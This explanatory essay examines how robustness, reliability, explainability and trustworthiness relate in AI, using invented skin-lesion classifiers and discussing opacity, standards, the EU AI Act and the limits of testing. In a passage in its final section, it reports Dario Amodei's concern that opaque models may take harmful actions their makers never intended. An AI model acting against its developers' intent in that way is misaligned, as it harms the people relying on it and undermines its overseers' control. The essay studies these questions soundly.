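# How robustness, explainability and trustworthiness are related in AI

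## What do robustness, reliability, explainability and trustworthiness mean?

Researchers, regulators and buyers want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be robust, reliable and explainable, and they usually group these properties under trustworthiness. Reliability is how often a system gives correct or acceptable results under stated conditions. Robustness is how well it keeps its performance when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or because someone is trying to fool it. Explainability is the extent to which anyone can give an understandable account of its outputs. Trustworthiness is the set of properties, of the system or the people behind it, that justify trusting it.

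These terms usually appear together. *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (Wu, Li and Bouvry, 2023) lists ten dimensions of trustworthy AI, including explainability, robustness, reliability, fairness, privacy and accountability. Such a list doesn't show how its items are related. Robustness might or might not make a system more reliable, and a system that people can explain might deserve more trust or might just be easier to talk about. The definitions, at least, allow a system to have some of these properties without the others. A toy example can show this, but it requires a little background on how AI systems are made.

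### Training and testing a model

In older, rule-based programming, a person writes rules and a machine applies them to data. In machine learning, as Wu and colleagues describe it, people supply data and specify the result they want, and the machine finds rules or patterns that produce it. To build a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions, for example, engineers would start with thousands of photographs, each labelled with a diagnosis. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program repeatedly feeds photographs through the function, compares each output with the diagnosis, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

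The function is often a neural network. A simple ancestor of these networks, the perceptron of 1958, takes inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each zero or one, and multiplies each by a weight. It outputs one if the sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. A deep neural network stacks many layers of such units, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Creel notes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) that modern networks also mix different kinds of units, and that the additions that improved their performance made them harder to understand.

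A model can score well on its training photographs by fitting their quirks, so engineers hold some photographs back and test the model on those. If it does well, it generalises, which Mindful Modeler's *No Free Dessert in Machine Learning* explains as the ability to predict carrying over from data the model has seen to data it hasn't. But the held-back photographs usually come from the same hospital, the same camera and the same sort of patient as the rest. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, starts from the observation that models with impressive accuracy under training conditions often fail badly, and in unexpected ways, when people use them. A difference between the data used for training and testing and the data the model meets in use is usually called distribution shift.

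### Known conditions and changed ones

*Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019) takes the word "reliability" from the engineering discipline that checks whether a bridge or a power plant performs as intended within specified limits. A claim of reliability therefore does not cover what happens beyond those limits. CSET's *Why improving AI reliability metrics may not lead to reliability* points out that NIST, the US standards institute, keeps to this distinction by using "given conditions" in its definition of reliability and "a variety of circumstances" in its definition of robustness.

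Others treat robustness as part of reliability. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a proposal to assess reliability by five properties: performance on data like the training data, robustness to distribution shift, robustness to deliberate attack, calibration (whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), and the ability to flag inputs unlike anything in training. Under this definition, a system that is not robust is also unreliable. This is reasonable, since few buyers want a system that works only in the laboratory, but it obscures the question of whether systems that perform well on data like their training data also perform well on other data. There is reason to keep that question open, since the same summary reports that the five measures were largely independent of one another, although some techniques improved all of them.

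The meaning of "robustness" is less settled. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) analysed 560 papers and concluded that the notion is "ill-defined". The general definition it found concerns errors in a model's parameters, yet the two main branches of research concern changes to its inputs. One branch studies adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model get them wrong. Researchers measure the size of the change by counting the pixels that differ, taking the straight-line distance between the two images, or taking the largest change to any single pixel. The other branch studies natural changes such as poor light and camera noise, which are more likely to occur in practice.

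*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) treats both as kinds of distribution shift, one artificial and one natural, and adds a third kind, caused by the system itself. For example, when a bank uses a model to decide on loans, some applicants change their details to get a better answer, and the population of applicants then differs from the one in the training data.

### Four invented classifiers

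In this invented example, a company makes software that sorts photographs of skin lesions into "benign" and "malignant". At the hospital that supplies the test photographs, 10 percent of the lesions are malignant, so a batch of 1,000 photographs contains 100 cancers. The company has built four versions of the software.

The one-camera version is a neural network that gets 95 percent of the test hospital's photographs right, or 50 mistakes in a batch of 1,000. At a clinic with a different camera, its accuracy falls to 70 percent, or 300 mistakes. The network is reliable at the test hospital but not robust, and the clinic could not have predicted the drop from the 95 percent figure. These numbers are made up, but the size of the drop is plausible. To illustrate current problems, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a cancer detector that loses 20 percent accuracy after slight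 changes in imaging procedure.

The always-benign version answers "benign" for every photograph, so shadows, stickers and new cameras don't change its answer. It scores 90 percent because 900 of the 1,000 lesions are benign, but it misses every cancer. At the clinic with the other camera, it scores 20 points higher than the one-camera version. The percentage of right answers is therefore not enough to show whether a system is reliable, since nobody would accept a cancer test that never finds cancer.

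The always-benign version also shows how easily a measure of robustness can go wrong. Certified robustness, a strict variety, guarantees that a model's classification stays the same for every input within a certain range. That classification can still be wrong, and the always-benign version would be certified for every photograph. Measuring accuracy under changed conditions helps somewhat, though *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (2025) objects that this common practice lacks a theoretical justification. At a clinic where 30 percent of lesions are malignant, the always-benign version's accuracy falls to 70 percent, though its answers stay the same. So "robust" is an incomplete description unless it specifies what stays stable and under which changes.

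A proof by Hornischer suggests that the always-benign version is less unusual than it seems. Suppose there is a distance between any two photographs, and fix a margin ε. Call the model's answer to a photograph robust if the model gives the same answer to every realistic photograph less than ε away. Now require every "malignant" answer to be robust. Suppose the model answers "malignant" to a realistic photograph s, and that s can be morphed gradually into any other realistic photograph t, passing only through realistic photographs. Then there is a chain s, s₁, s₂, …, t in which each photograph is less than ε from the next. Because the answer to s is robust, s₁ also gets "malignant". That answer must be robust too, so s₂ gets "malignant", and so on to t. The model therefore answers "malignant" to every realistic photograph or to none.

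The assumption about morphing is plausible but not certain, and Hornischer's main theorem replaces it with four general principles about robustness and trustworthiness. Both versions of the argument are against an ideal of robustness that requires the same fixed margin around every input. A useful classifier has to draw a line somewhere, and a small change is enough to move a photograph near that line across it. Hornischer considers letting the margin vary from input to input, but finds that guarantee too weak and regards a probabilistic notion as a more promising start. A classifier can still be robust for most photographs that a clinic will ever take.

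The ruler version answers "malignant" if there is a ruler in the picture and "benign" if there isn't. It is fully explainable, because anyone can understand this rule completely, but it is neither reliable nor robust. Suppose doctors at the test hospital tend to lay a ruler beside lesions that worry them, and a ruler appears in photographs of 60 of the 100 malignant lesions and 240 of the 900 benign ones. The software then gets 60 + 660 = 720 of the 1,000 photographs right, or 72 percent. At a clinic with the same share of cancers where staff put a ruler in every picture, it gets 10 percent right.

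The explanation is still worth having, because any doctor who saw the rule would refuse to use the software. If rulers had appeared beside every cancer and nothing else, the ruler version would have scored 100 percent on held-back photographs from the test hospital, and only someone who knew the rule could have foreseen the problem. Researchers call reliance on such a cue shortcut learning. Hornischer cites the standard example of a model that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails on cows in other places. Creel describes a similar problem in a Google network. When researchers generated images that the network would strongly classify as dumbbells, many included a forearm and biceps, perhaps because the training photographs had rarely shown a dumbbell without somebody lifting it.

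The remaining version, the sealed one, is a neural network that works well at every hospital and with every camera, but nobody can say how it works. It is reliable and robust without being explainable. Whether a doctor should act on its answers is a much harder question than for the other three versions, partly because "nobody can say how it works" can mean several things.

### Kinds of opacity

A system is opaque, or in everyday terms a "black box", when people cannot survey or understand its relevant steps. Most philosophers start from a definition that concerns computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know every element of it that is relevant to knowledge. The process is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given the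 person's nature. Opacity in this sense depends on the person, the time and what counts as relevant. For example, one mathematician needs to check a step in a proof that another skips as trivial.

Many processes meet this definition of opacity. An essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) observes that people have long dealt with opaque natural, psychological and social processes. Much of what a brain does is inaccessible to its owner, even where the owner can track its inputs and outputs. If so, opacity alone doesn't set neural networks apart. Humphreys traces what is new to the automation of science since the 1940s, which made parts of the path from a theory to its application inaccessible to the people who rely on the result.

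Creel thinks Humphreys puts too much weight on speed. Even the simplest computation runs too fast for a person to follow, but a programmer can still understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Slowing down a large program doesn't help much, because checking it line by line could take longer than a human life. Somebody who did trace one input through to one output would understand that path but not the program as a whole.

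She proposes three kinds of transparency instead of one. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the whole system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data. Each can be present without the others. For instance, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same function with two standard cosmology packages and discovered coding errors that their field had not known about. Everyone understood the software's purpose, but it lacked structural transparency. Cosmic rays can also flip bits and corrupt the data in telescopes that fly on balloons, and no one could detect this from the algorithm or the code.

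Engineers who build a deep neural network know the learning algorithm and can read every weight. If the network is small enough, they can trace how each unit responds to a new image and so work out the answer in advance. But on Creel's analysis, they lack functional transparency with respect to the algorithm that training produced. They can't say why all those small steps add up to a correct classification or how much each unit contributed. The rule exists only as a mass of weights, which nobody has translated into terms like "irregular border". The sealed version has this problem. The failure of the one-camera version is different, because someone who knew only which camera had taken the training photographs could have worried about a new camera without understanding the network at all. Providing that information would have improved run transparency with little effort.

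Philosophers disagree about whether opacity belongs to the system or to the person facing it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, finds this ambiguity throughout the debate. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, allow for both. A system is opaque in practice when its users lack the skill to examine it, or when it has too many connections for even an expert to work through. It is opaque in principle when no human could understand it. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from the limits of any person.

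Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, add two more kinds of opacity: methodological opacity, where developers can't easily access the coding practices behind a system, and semantic opacity, where it is unclear what a system's parts represent in the world. They also object to treating transparency as simply the opposite of opacity, as Creel does, because people tend to regard opacity as all or nothing while transparency comes in degrees. This objection only slightly weakens Creel's scheme, which already allows a system to be transparent in one respect and opaque in another.

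### Following a model and explaining it

Interpretability is how far a person can follow the workings of the model itself. Under a demanding test that Creel takes from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, a model is interpretable if a person given the input and the parameters could step through every calculation in a reasonable time. The always-benign version passes, and so does the ruler version if we take its ability to detect a ruler as given, but a deep network does not.

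Explainability is broader because it also covers post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after a trained model has given its output. A well-known example is LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME takes one case, such as a patient for whom a model has output "flu", and runs the model on similar cases without examining its internals. It then fits a much simpler model, a weighted sum of a few factors, to the outputs. The doctor sees the most influential factors, with sneezing and headache counting towards flu and the absence of fatigue counting against it. An explanation that scores each part of the input for its influence on the output is called a feature attribution.

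Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Creel notes that the LIME list can match the model's behaviour for patients similar to this one, but the original model weighed hundreds or thousands of tiny factors and never built a weighted sum of three or four symptoms. If the company added LIME to the sealed version, doctors would get an understandable account of each answer, but the network itself would be as hard to follow as before.

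Predictability, how well someone can forecast a system's outputs or failures before they occur, is another property. The invented classifiers suggest some caution about Wood and Rebera's plausible claim that the behaviour of opaque systems "cannot be as reliably predicted". Anyone who can see the photograph can forecast every answer the ruler version will give, but not which answers will be wrong. Nobody can work out the sealed version's next answer by understanding its rule, but a long enough test record would allow a decent forecast of how often it errs.

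### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude someone takes toward a person or thing, and trustworthiness is a quality of that person or thing. Wu and colleagues remark that people often use the words interchangeably, and see little difference themselves. Durán and Pozzi describe cases in which one occurs without the other. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her as a competent professional, but she did not deserve it, and they would have changed their minds had they known she was unqualified. The opposite mistake, failing to trust a trustworthy speaker, often comes from prejudice about the speaker's gender, race or social class, which Durán and Pozzi discuss by drawing on the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Durán and Pozzi also claim that trust entails trustworthiness and vice versa, which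 can't be right as it stands if Alemi's patients trusted her.

Users of software can make both mistakes. A clinic that buys the always-benign version because it is 90 percent accurate is in much the same position as Alemi's patients. A doctor who ignores the sealed version merely because it is a machine, even though its record is better than hers, makes the prejudiced listener's mistake. The goal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right. The one-camera version would therefore deserve a good deal of trust at the test hospital and very little at the clinic.

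Some of what people call trust in AI may only be reliance. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, and to feel disappointed but not betrayed if it fails. People ordinarily rely on a car or a lamp in this way. Many philosophers think trust is reliance plus a further moral or psychological element, but they disagree about what that element is and whether it could ever be appropriate to trust software.

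Hornischer finds it plausible that trustworthiness implies robustness, but the always-benign version shows that the converse is false. Whether trustworthiness also requires that somebody can explain the system is far more contested. Many authors think transparency provides the reasons to believe an output. Computational reliabilism, which Durán and Pozzi present as the main rival view, holds that evidence of an algorithm's reliability can justify belief in its outputs without insight into its workings. By that standard, the sealed version might qualify as trustworthy. Invented classifiers can show only that the properties are separable. They cannot show whether robustness, reliability and explainability tend to support one another in real models, or which of them a doctor needs in order to be justified in trusting a model's answer.

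## How do laws and standards connect the concepts?

A company that wanted to sell the lesion software would soon encounter official documents that call for all of these properties. The most influential are the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, the international standard for AI terminology, and the EU's AI Act. All four connect trustworthiness with robustness and some form of explanation, but they define the terms differently and offer little evidence for the connections.

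### The European guidelines

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. It lists seven requirements for such AI: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability.

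Reliability has no entry of its own but comes under technical robustness and safety, along with accuracy, reproducibility, security and a fallback plan. The full text describes a reliable system as one that works properly with a range of inputs and situations, which is close to what NIST calls robustness. So the one-camera version is unreliable by the European definition, but would be reliable at the test hospital by NIST's.

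The guidelines place explainability under transparency. The experts wanted explanations suited to the person receiving them, but they accepted that it isn't always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For such "black box" systems they proposed other measures, such as keeping records that auditors can trace and disclosing what the system can and can't do. The guidelines therefore don't rule out an accurate network that nobody can explain.

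The experts also said that the seven requirements are equally important and support each other. They gave little argument for the second claim, which is somewhat at odds with their own warning that making a system more explainable may make it less accurate.

### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary. NIST is revising it, and in the July 2025 AI Action Plan the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those instructions don't concern robustness or explainability.

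The framework's chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), also lists seven characteristics, but it gives two of them special roles. "Valid and reliable" is a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and NIST's diagram shows it as the base for the others. "Accountable and transparent" appears as a vertical box beside the rest because it relates to all of them. The other five are safe; secure and resilient; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair with harmful bias managed.

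NIST places robustness in the base, where it contributes to validity, meaning objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific use. It warns that robustness and accuracy can conflict. It also expects a robust system to minimise harm to people in unexpected settings, as well as keep its scores stable. The always-benign version would do badly by this standard in any new clinic, because every mistake it makes is a missed cancer.

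NIST defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output given its purpose. It summarizes transparency as "what happened", explainability as "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability as "why" it did and what the decision means to the user. For the ruler version, the "how" is that the software checks for a ruler. Its output means that somebody put a ruler in the picture, and a doctor learns very little about the lesion from that. Many researchers would call a model interpretable if people can read it step by step, but that is closer to what NIST calls explainability.

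The practical argument for explainable systems is that engineers can debug, monitor and audit them more easily. NIST also assumes that people perceive risk because they can't make sense of a system's output. That can't be generally true, since the ruler version looks riskier to anyone who understands it.

According to NIST, a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system has those qualities, and to keep determining it as the system changes. An opaque system may be as good as its makers believe, but other people would have difficulty confirming it.

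NIST acknowledges trade-offs, for example between accuracy and interpretability or between interpretability and privacy. It says analysis can show how large a trade-off is but can't resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. It also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Taken literally, that would make the sealed version no more trustworthy than a useless system that is equally hard to explain. NIST avoids this by accepting that not every characteristic matters in every setting. That is sensible, but it leaves much of the decision to whoever chooses which characteristics matter.

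### The international standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a common vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022. It defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results, and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances. Under its definitions, a predictable system lets people make reliable assumptions about its output, and an explainable system expresses the important factors behind a result in a way that humans can understand. The standard defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way.

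"Any circumstances" is much stronger than NIST's "a variety of circumstances", and no useful classifier could satisfy it. The lesion software, for example, can't maintain its performance when the camera's lens cap is on. arc42, a website that collects definitions of software qualities, quotes an equally sweeping definition from a related standard, ISO/IEC 25059, but that one requires a system to maintain its "functional correctness". This term is clearer, because software engineers often use "performance" to mean speed.

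ISO/IEC 22989 defines predictability and explainability separately. Its definition of predictability doesn't require anyone to know why an output occurs, so a long test record might contribute to predictability. Feature attributions like LIME's fit the definition of explainability quite well, provided the factors they list did influence the result. A note to that definition connects explainability with the question "why", which NIST reserves for interpretability. A vendor and a buyer who use different documents could therefore easily agree on a word but expect different things from it.

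The definition of trustworthiness is the least demanding of the definitions because it depends entirely on what stakeholders expect. If a clinic asks only for 90 percent accuracy on the test hospital's photographs, the version that always answers "benign" meets that expectation, and anyone can verify that it does.

Standards and guidelines differ on how robustness relates to reliability. In an introduction to methods for assessing neural networks, ISO/IEC (2023) notes that ISO/IEC 25059 treats robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability. The European guidelines instead place reliability under robustness. An earlier report in the same series (ISO/IEC, 2021) lists robustness, reliability, accuracy and safety side by side as desirable properties. Whether a certificate of "reliability" covers robustness to a change of camera therefore depends on which document the certifier used.

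### The AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is the only one of these documents with the force of law. Its main design duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring and assessing credit, and many that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The Act defines many terms, but not robustness, explainability or trustworthiness. Its preamble cites the seven principles of 2019 and describes them as non-binding.

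Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Its robustness provisions cover errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mention backups and fail-safe plans as remedies. They also cover systems that continue to learn after sale, whose biased outputs could feed back into their future inputs. The Act places adversarial examples and poisoned training data under cybersecurity, whereas machine-learning researchers usually study them under robustness, together with errors and faults.

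Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers, the organisations that use a system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers meet most of this requirement through the instructions for use, which must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity they have tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. Information that helps to explain outputs is required only where applicable. If the makers of the one-camera version knew that its accuracy fell with other cameras, they would have to say so. This kind of transparency supports robustness by disclosing test results, whether or not anyone can follow how the model works.

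Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation, from the deployer of a high-risk system, of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision rests on the system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It extends only to listed uses such as credit and hiring, so a patient whose lesion was misclassified by software that is high-risk only as a medical device couldn't invoke it. The deployer also has to explain only the decision, which is less than explaining the model. A bank could describe which facts counted against an applicant and how its staff used the score, and the article doesn't specify how faithfully that account must describe what the model computed.

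The duties in Articles 13 and 15 were originally due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The bodies had not finished them when the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025. This matters especially for Article 15, because "an appropriate level" of robustness means little in practice until somebody specifies the tests.

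### Lists, layers and interactions

A flat list like the seven European requirements is easy to use, and in July 2020 the expert group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. But a team can complete each item separately without noticing that work on one has made another worse.

Layered models treat some properties as the foundation for others, as NIST does with reliability. In *Trustworthy AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Zuluaga, Išgum and Bach Cuadra arrange the seven European principles in tiers, with technical robustness as the foundation. The core tier covers the training data, the model and the labels, including privacy and fairness. Here, engineers would check images for artefacts, collect them from varied scanners and populations, and check that the experts' labels are correct, since the same kind of labels are later used to test the model.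 The feedback tier adds human oversight. The system estimates its own uncertainty, automatic checks flag poor outputs, and a clinician can correct them. The final, explainable tier makes the system's decisions and limits understandable to everyone involved. In this scheme, each tier brings a higher level of trust.

This is a reasonable order in which to build a system, because explaining the one-camera version's answers would not add images from a second camera to its training data. But this order is too simple as an account of how the properties depend on one another. The ruler version's rule shows that that version is unreliable, so the top tier can supply evidence about the bottom one. Zuluaga and colleagues also note that some explanation methods reveal unintended cues, and that clinicians' involvement in the feedback tier makes the whole system more robust. Their paper offers a perspective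 and a review of techniques, and doesn't test whether systems with more tiers deserve more trust.

Other researchers leave out the foundation and study how the goals affect one another. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, mapped how the properties support or work against one another and argued that combining separate improvements does not guarantee a more trustworthy system. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, examined every pair of five goals (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty). For all ten pairs, he found examples in which pursuing either goal harmed the other.

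One of his cases starts with privacy. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε and δ are close to zero, adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result, so the model can't reveal much about that person. The usual method for achieving this computes a gradient for each record, which determines how that record would change the model's parameters. It shortens any gradient longer than a maximum length C to that length, then averages the gradients and adds random noise.

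The harm to fairness comes from the cutting. Suppose a batch has nine records from a well-represented group, each with a gradient of length 1, and one record from a small group that the model handles badly, with a gradient of length 4. Before cutting, the small group's record supplies 4 of the 13 units of total length, or 31 percent. After cutting with C = 1, it supplies 1 of 10, or 10 percent. The model then learns less from the errors that most need correcting, and the accuracy gap between the groups tends to widen. Private training can also harm explanations. Saifullah and colleagues (2024), whom Cresswell cites, found that it severely reduced the faithfulness of post-hoc explanations across many kinds of model and data.

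Making a model more robust can weaken privacy. The standard defence against adversarial examples is to train the model on altered inputs, which can increase the influence of individual records on the model. That makes it easier for an attacker to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from a cancer registry, knowing that a person's record was included would reveal their diagnosis. Cresswell reports that Song and colleagues (2019) tested six defences against adversarial examples, and all six made these privacy attacks more successful than they were against an undefended model.

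Cresswell says he looked for cases of harm, so his survey doesn't show how often the goals help one another. Most tests he cites suggest that private training makes models easier to fool, but at least one suggests the opposite, and other researchers have found interventions that improve fairness and robustness together. The survey still establishes that we can't assume the goals support one another.

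Cresswell's fictional SiloBank shows how an organisation can go wrong by handling these goals separately. Separate teams approve a credit model's robustness, explanations and fairness. The privacy team then asks for more protection, the developers retrain the model with a privacy-preserving method, and nobody repeats the fairness test. Months later, the bank is in the news for turning down financially secure women. Cresswell advises organisations to rank the goals for each application before building anything, and to measure how each fix affects all the other goals. Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, contains a milder version of this idea. It requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements might interact when applied together.

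### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Article 9 also requires providers to reduce a system's remaining risks until they are judged acceptable. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, object that the EU thereby conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, they conclude that the EU has a simplistic idea of trust and promises more than regulation can deliver. They worry that public trust in AI systems won't match how trustworthy the systems are.

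The risk of using an AI system can be acceptable even if its answers don't deserve full trust. A regulator might approve the one-camera version for remote clinics because 70 percent accuracy is better than no examination at all. That risk might well be acceptable, but it wouldn't follow that a patient should trust a "benign" answer as she would trust a dermatologist's. Calibrated trust would also vary from site to site, even though the approval is the same everywhere.

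In the EU's defence, regulators enforcing a product law must either allow a product or keep it off the market, and they can't license degrees of trust. On this view, the objection applies to the word "trustworthy" in the Act's stated purpose, not to the duties the Act imposes. Under Article 13, deployers also get some of the information they need to adjust their trust to the circumstances, but patients don't. A defender could add that the 2019 guidelines had a richer notion of trustworthiness, which included ethics and law as well as robustness, but this is less persuasive now that the seven principles appear only in the Act's preamble and not in its binding text.

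NIST avoids conflating trustworthiness with acceptable risk by describing trustworthiness as a social concept that ranges across a spectrum. The drawback is that its framework has no general threshold at which a system becomes trustworthy enough to use. The EU needs a threshold, and it can reasonably base one on risk. Laux and colleagues' objection is still a good one against anyone who treats the resulting approval as a reason to believe a particular answer from a system.

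## Does opacity make a model's behaviour hard to predict?

A regulator who approves lesion software for remote clinics is acting on a forecast of how it will behave there. Many people doubt that anyone can make such a forecast for an opaque system. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can forecast a system's behaviour in new conditions only from its track record or from knowledge of its mechanism.
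2. A track record covers only conditions like those in which people tested the system.
3. Opacity deprives people of knowledge of the mechanism.
4. Once a system is in use, it meets conditions unlike the tested ones.
5. Therefore nobody can forecast how an opaque system will behave in those conditions.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei thinks developers grow AI models more than they build them, controlling the general conditions but not the exact result. He worries about models taking harmful actions their makers never intended. Because nobody understands the models' internal mechanisms, he argues, "we cannot meaningfully predict such behaviors", which makes them hard to rule out. He also thinks opacity keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical jobs, because nobody can fully set the limits of what a model will do and a few mistakes could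 do great damage.

Yampolskiy (2019) reaches a similar-sounding conclusion in *Unpredictability of AI*, but his proof doesn't depend on opacity, and he notes that unpredictability is "not the same as unexplainability". He argues that if a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. The proof has a gap, because someone with a copy of the system might predict its decisions by running the copy, without becoming any smarter. Even if the proof worked, it would apply only to systems smarter than everyone, so it gives no reason to think that a lesion classifier is hard to predict. For the systems it does cover, it would rule out only precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy allows that statistical forecasts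 can beat chance.

### What testing can forecast

Predicting a model's behaviour can mean predicting its overall error rate, which cases it will get wrong, what it will output on a particular case, or how it will behave in conditions unlike any tested. Opacity matters much more for some of these predictions than for others.

The overall error rate is the easiest to predict. The one-camera version made 50 mistakes on 1,000 photographs, so its long-run error rate at the test hospital is probably between 4 and 6.5 percent. This calculation doesn't depend on how the network works, and it would give the same range for a simple rule that made the same number of mistakes.

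Now suppose the company runs the sealed version on 3,000 photographs and it makes no mistakes at all. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 0.001, so the company can put the failure rate below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3.)

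The rule holds only if future cases resemble the tested ones and the trials are independent. If the company took ten photographs each of 300 lesions, it has closer to 300 independent trials than 3,000, and the limit is closer to 1 percent. Independence can also fail in less obvious ways with AI systems. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which AI programs built on the same model tended to fail together, so a company that uses one to check another can't calculate the chance that both fail by multiplying their failure rates.

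Very rare failures are a more serious problem. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of flight for a single aircraft. Nobody can do that before an aircraft enters service, so engineers also have to reason from its design. They can't reason from an opaque model's design in the same way, which is a disadvantage even in familiar conditions.

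Predicting which cases a model will get wrong is harder, but testing helps here too. The company can sort its test photographs by skin type or camera and see where the mistakes cluster. Many models also give a confidence score with each answer, and if low scores tend to go with mistakes, a doctor can double-check the photographs with low scores. Nobody has to understand how the model works to use either method, though neither will catch every mistake.

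The company can find out what the model outputs for a particular photograph by running a copy of the model. With the ruler version, a person can predict the output from a glance at the photograph, and opacity takes that ability away. Experiments with people are needed to test whether explanations restore some of it. The loss is small if the company is asking about one photograph, but much larger if it wants to know what the model would do with every photograph that a clinic might ever take.

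### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Testing has the most trouble with new conditions, partly because of a problem called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found this problem across many kinds of model. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that all do about equally well on held-back data. Which one it returns may depend on choices that nobody thought important, such as the random seed, a number that determines, among other things, a network's starting parameters.

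The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies performed almost identically on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not clearly predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

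The copies also made different mistakes. On average, two copies disagreed on 16 percent of the ordinary photographs and 51 percent of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. A larger network, then close to the best available, was more accurate, and its copies disagreed less often. But the standard deviation of their accuracy was still 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

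Medical software had the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values in the last stage of training. They compared two versions closely and found that confidence matched accuracy about equally well in both for the four types of camera in the training data, but that the match differed markedly between them for a fifth type. They also trained ten versions of a network that classifies skin conditions, and found tentative signs that accuracy on one skin type varied with the starting values.

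This problem differs from the one in the ruler version. D'Amour and colleagues cite Winkler and colleagues (2019), who found that a real skin-lesion network relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any network trained to do as well as possible on such photographs would use the ink, so a person who studied the photographs could foresee the failure without examining the network's internals. When training is underspecified, studying the data is not enough, because the data don't determine which of the equally good models training will produce. People have to test the specific model they intend to use, in the conditions they care about.

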